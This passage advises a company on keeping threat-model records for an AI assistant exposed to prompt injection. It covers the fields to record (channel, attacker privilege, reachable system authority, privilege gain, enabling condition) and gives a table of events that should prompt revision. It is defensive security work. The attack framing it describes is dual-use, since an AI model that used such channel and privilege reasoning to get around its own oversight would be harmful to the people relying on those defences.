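The company can leave a lot out of the threat model. If the privilege gain is empty, it needs only one line explaining why, because the attacker's knowledge and persistence don't matter for that goal. Write control and the reading trigger are usually properties of the channel, so the company can record them once for everyone who uses that channel. It can replace the list of knowledge items with "assume everything" wherever it is willing to pay for defences that hold against a fully informed attacker. It can omit the goal if the privilege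 gain is specific enough to make the worst outcome obvious.

The threat model should include how many attempts the attacker gets and what feedback they see if a defence works only some of the time, as a filter does, but can omit both if the software makes the action impossible. The shortest useful record contains the attacker, the channel, the attacker's privilege, the system authority they can reach, the privilege they gain and the date.

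The condition that makes the attack possible is also worth recording. Mao and colleagues stored it with each weakness they found. The customer's record would read "works because the ordering software doesn't check who placed the order". When a developer adds the check, anyone reading that line can see that the record needs revising. In one set of tests, repairs aimed at such conditions lowered the attack success rate by 14.4 points more, on average, than the best general defence.

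The company should revise a record when something it describes changes.

| Event | Entries to revise |
|---|---|
| The assistant gains or loses a tool or permission | System authority reachable, privilege gain |
| A channel opens, or new people can write to an existing one | Add a record, then check what triggers reading and which sessions load the text |
| The company changes the model, system prompt or a filter | Knowledge items, evidence |
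| The prompt leaks, or someone who knows it leaves | Knowledge items |
| The company changes a message limit or what its replies reveal | Attempts, feedback |
| Someone changes roles | Attacker privilege, privilege gain |
| An attack succeeds here or on a similar product | Evidence, and any entry that the attack proved wrong |

Developers are more likely to make these revisions if they are part of work they already do. The company could reject any code change that adds a tool without also updating the affected records. This rule wouldn't catch a supplier who replaces the model without announcing it, so someone should also repeat the tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.
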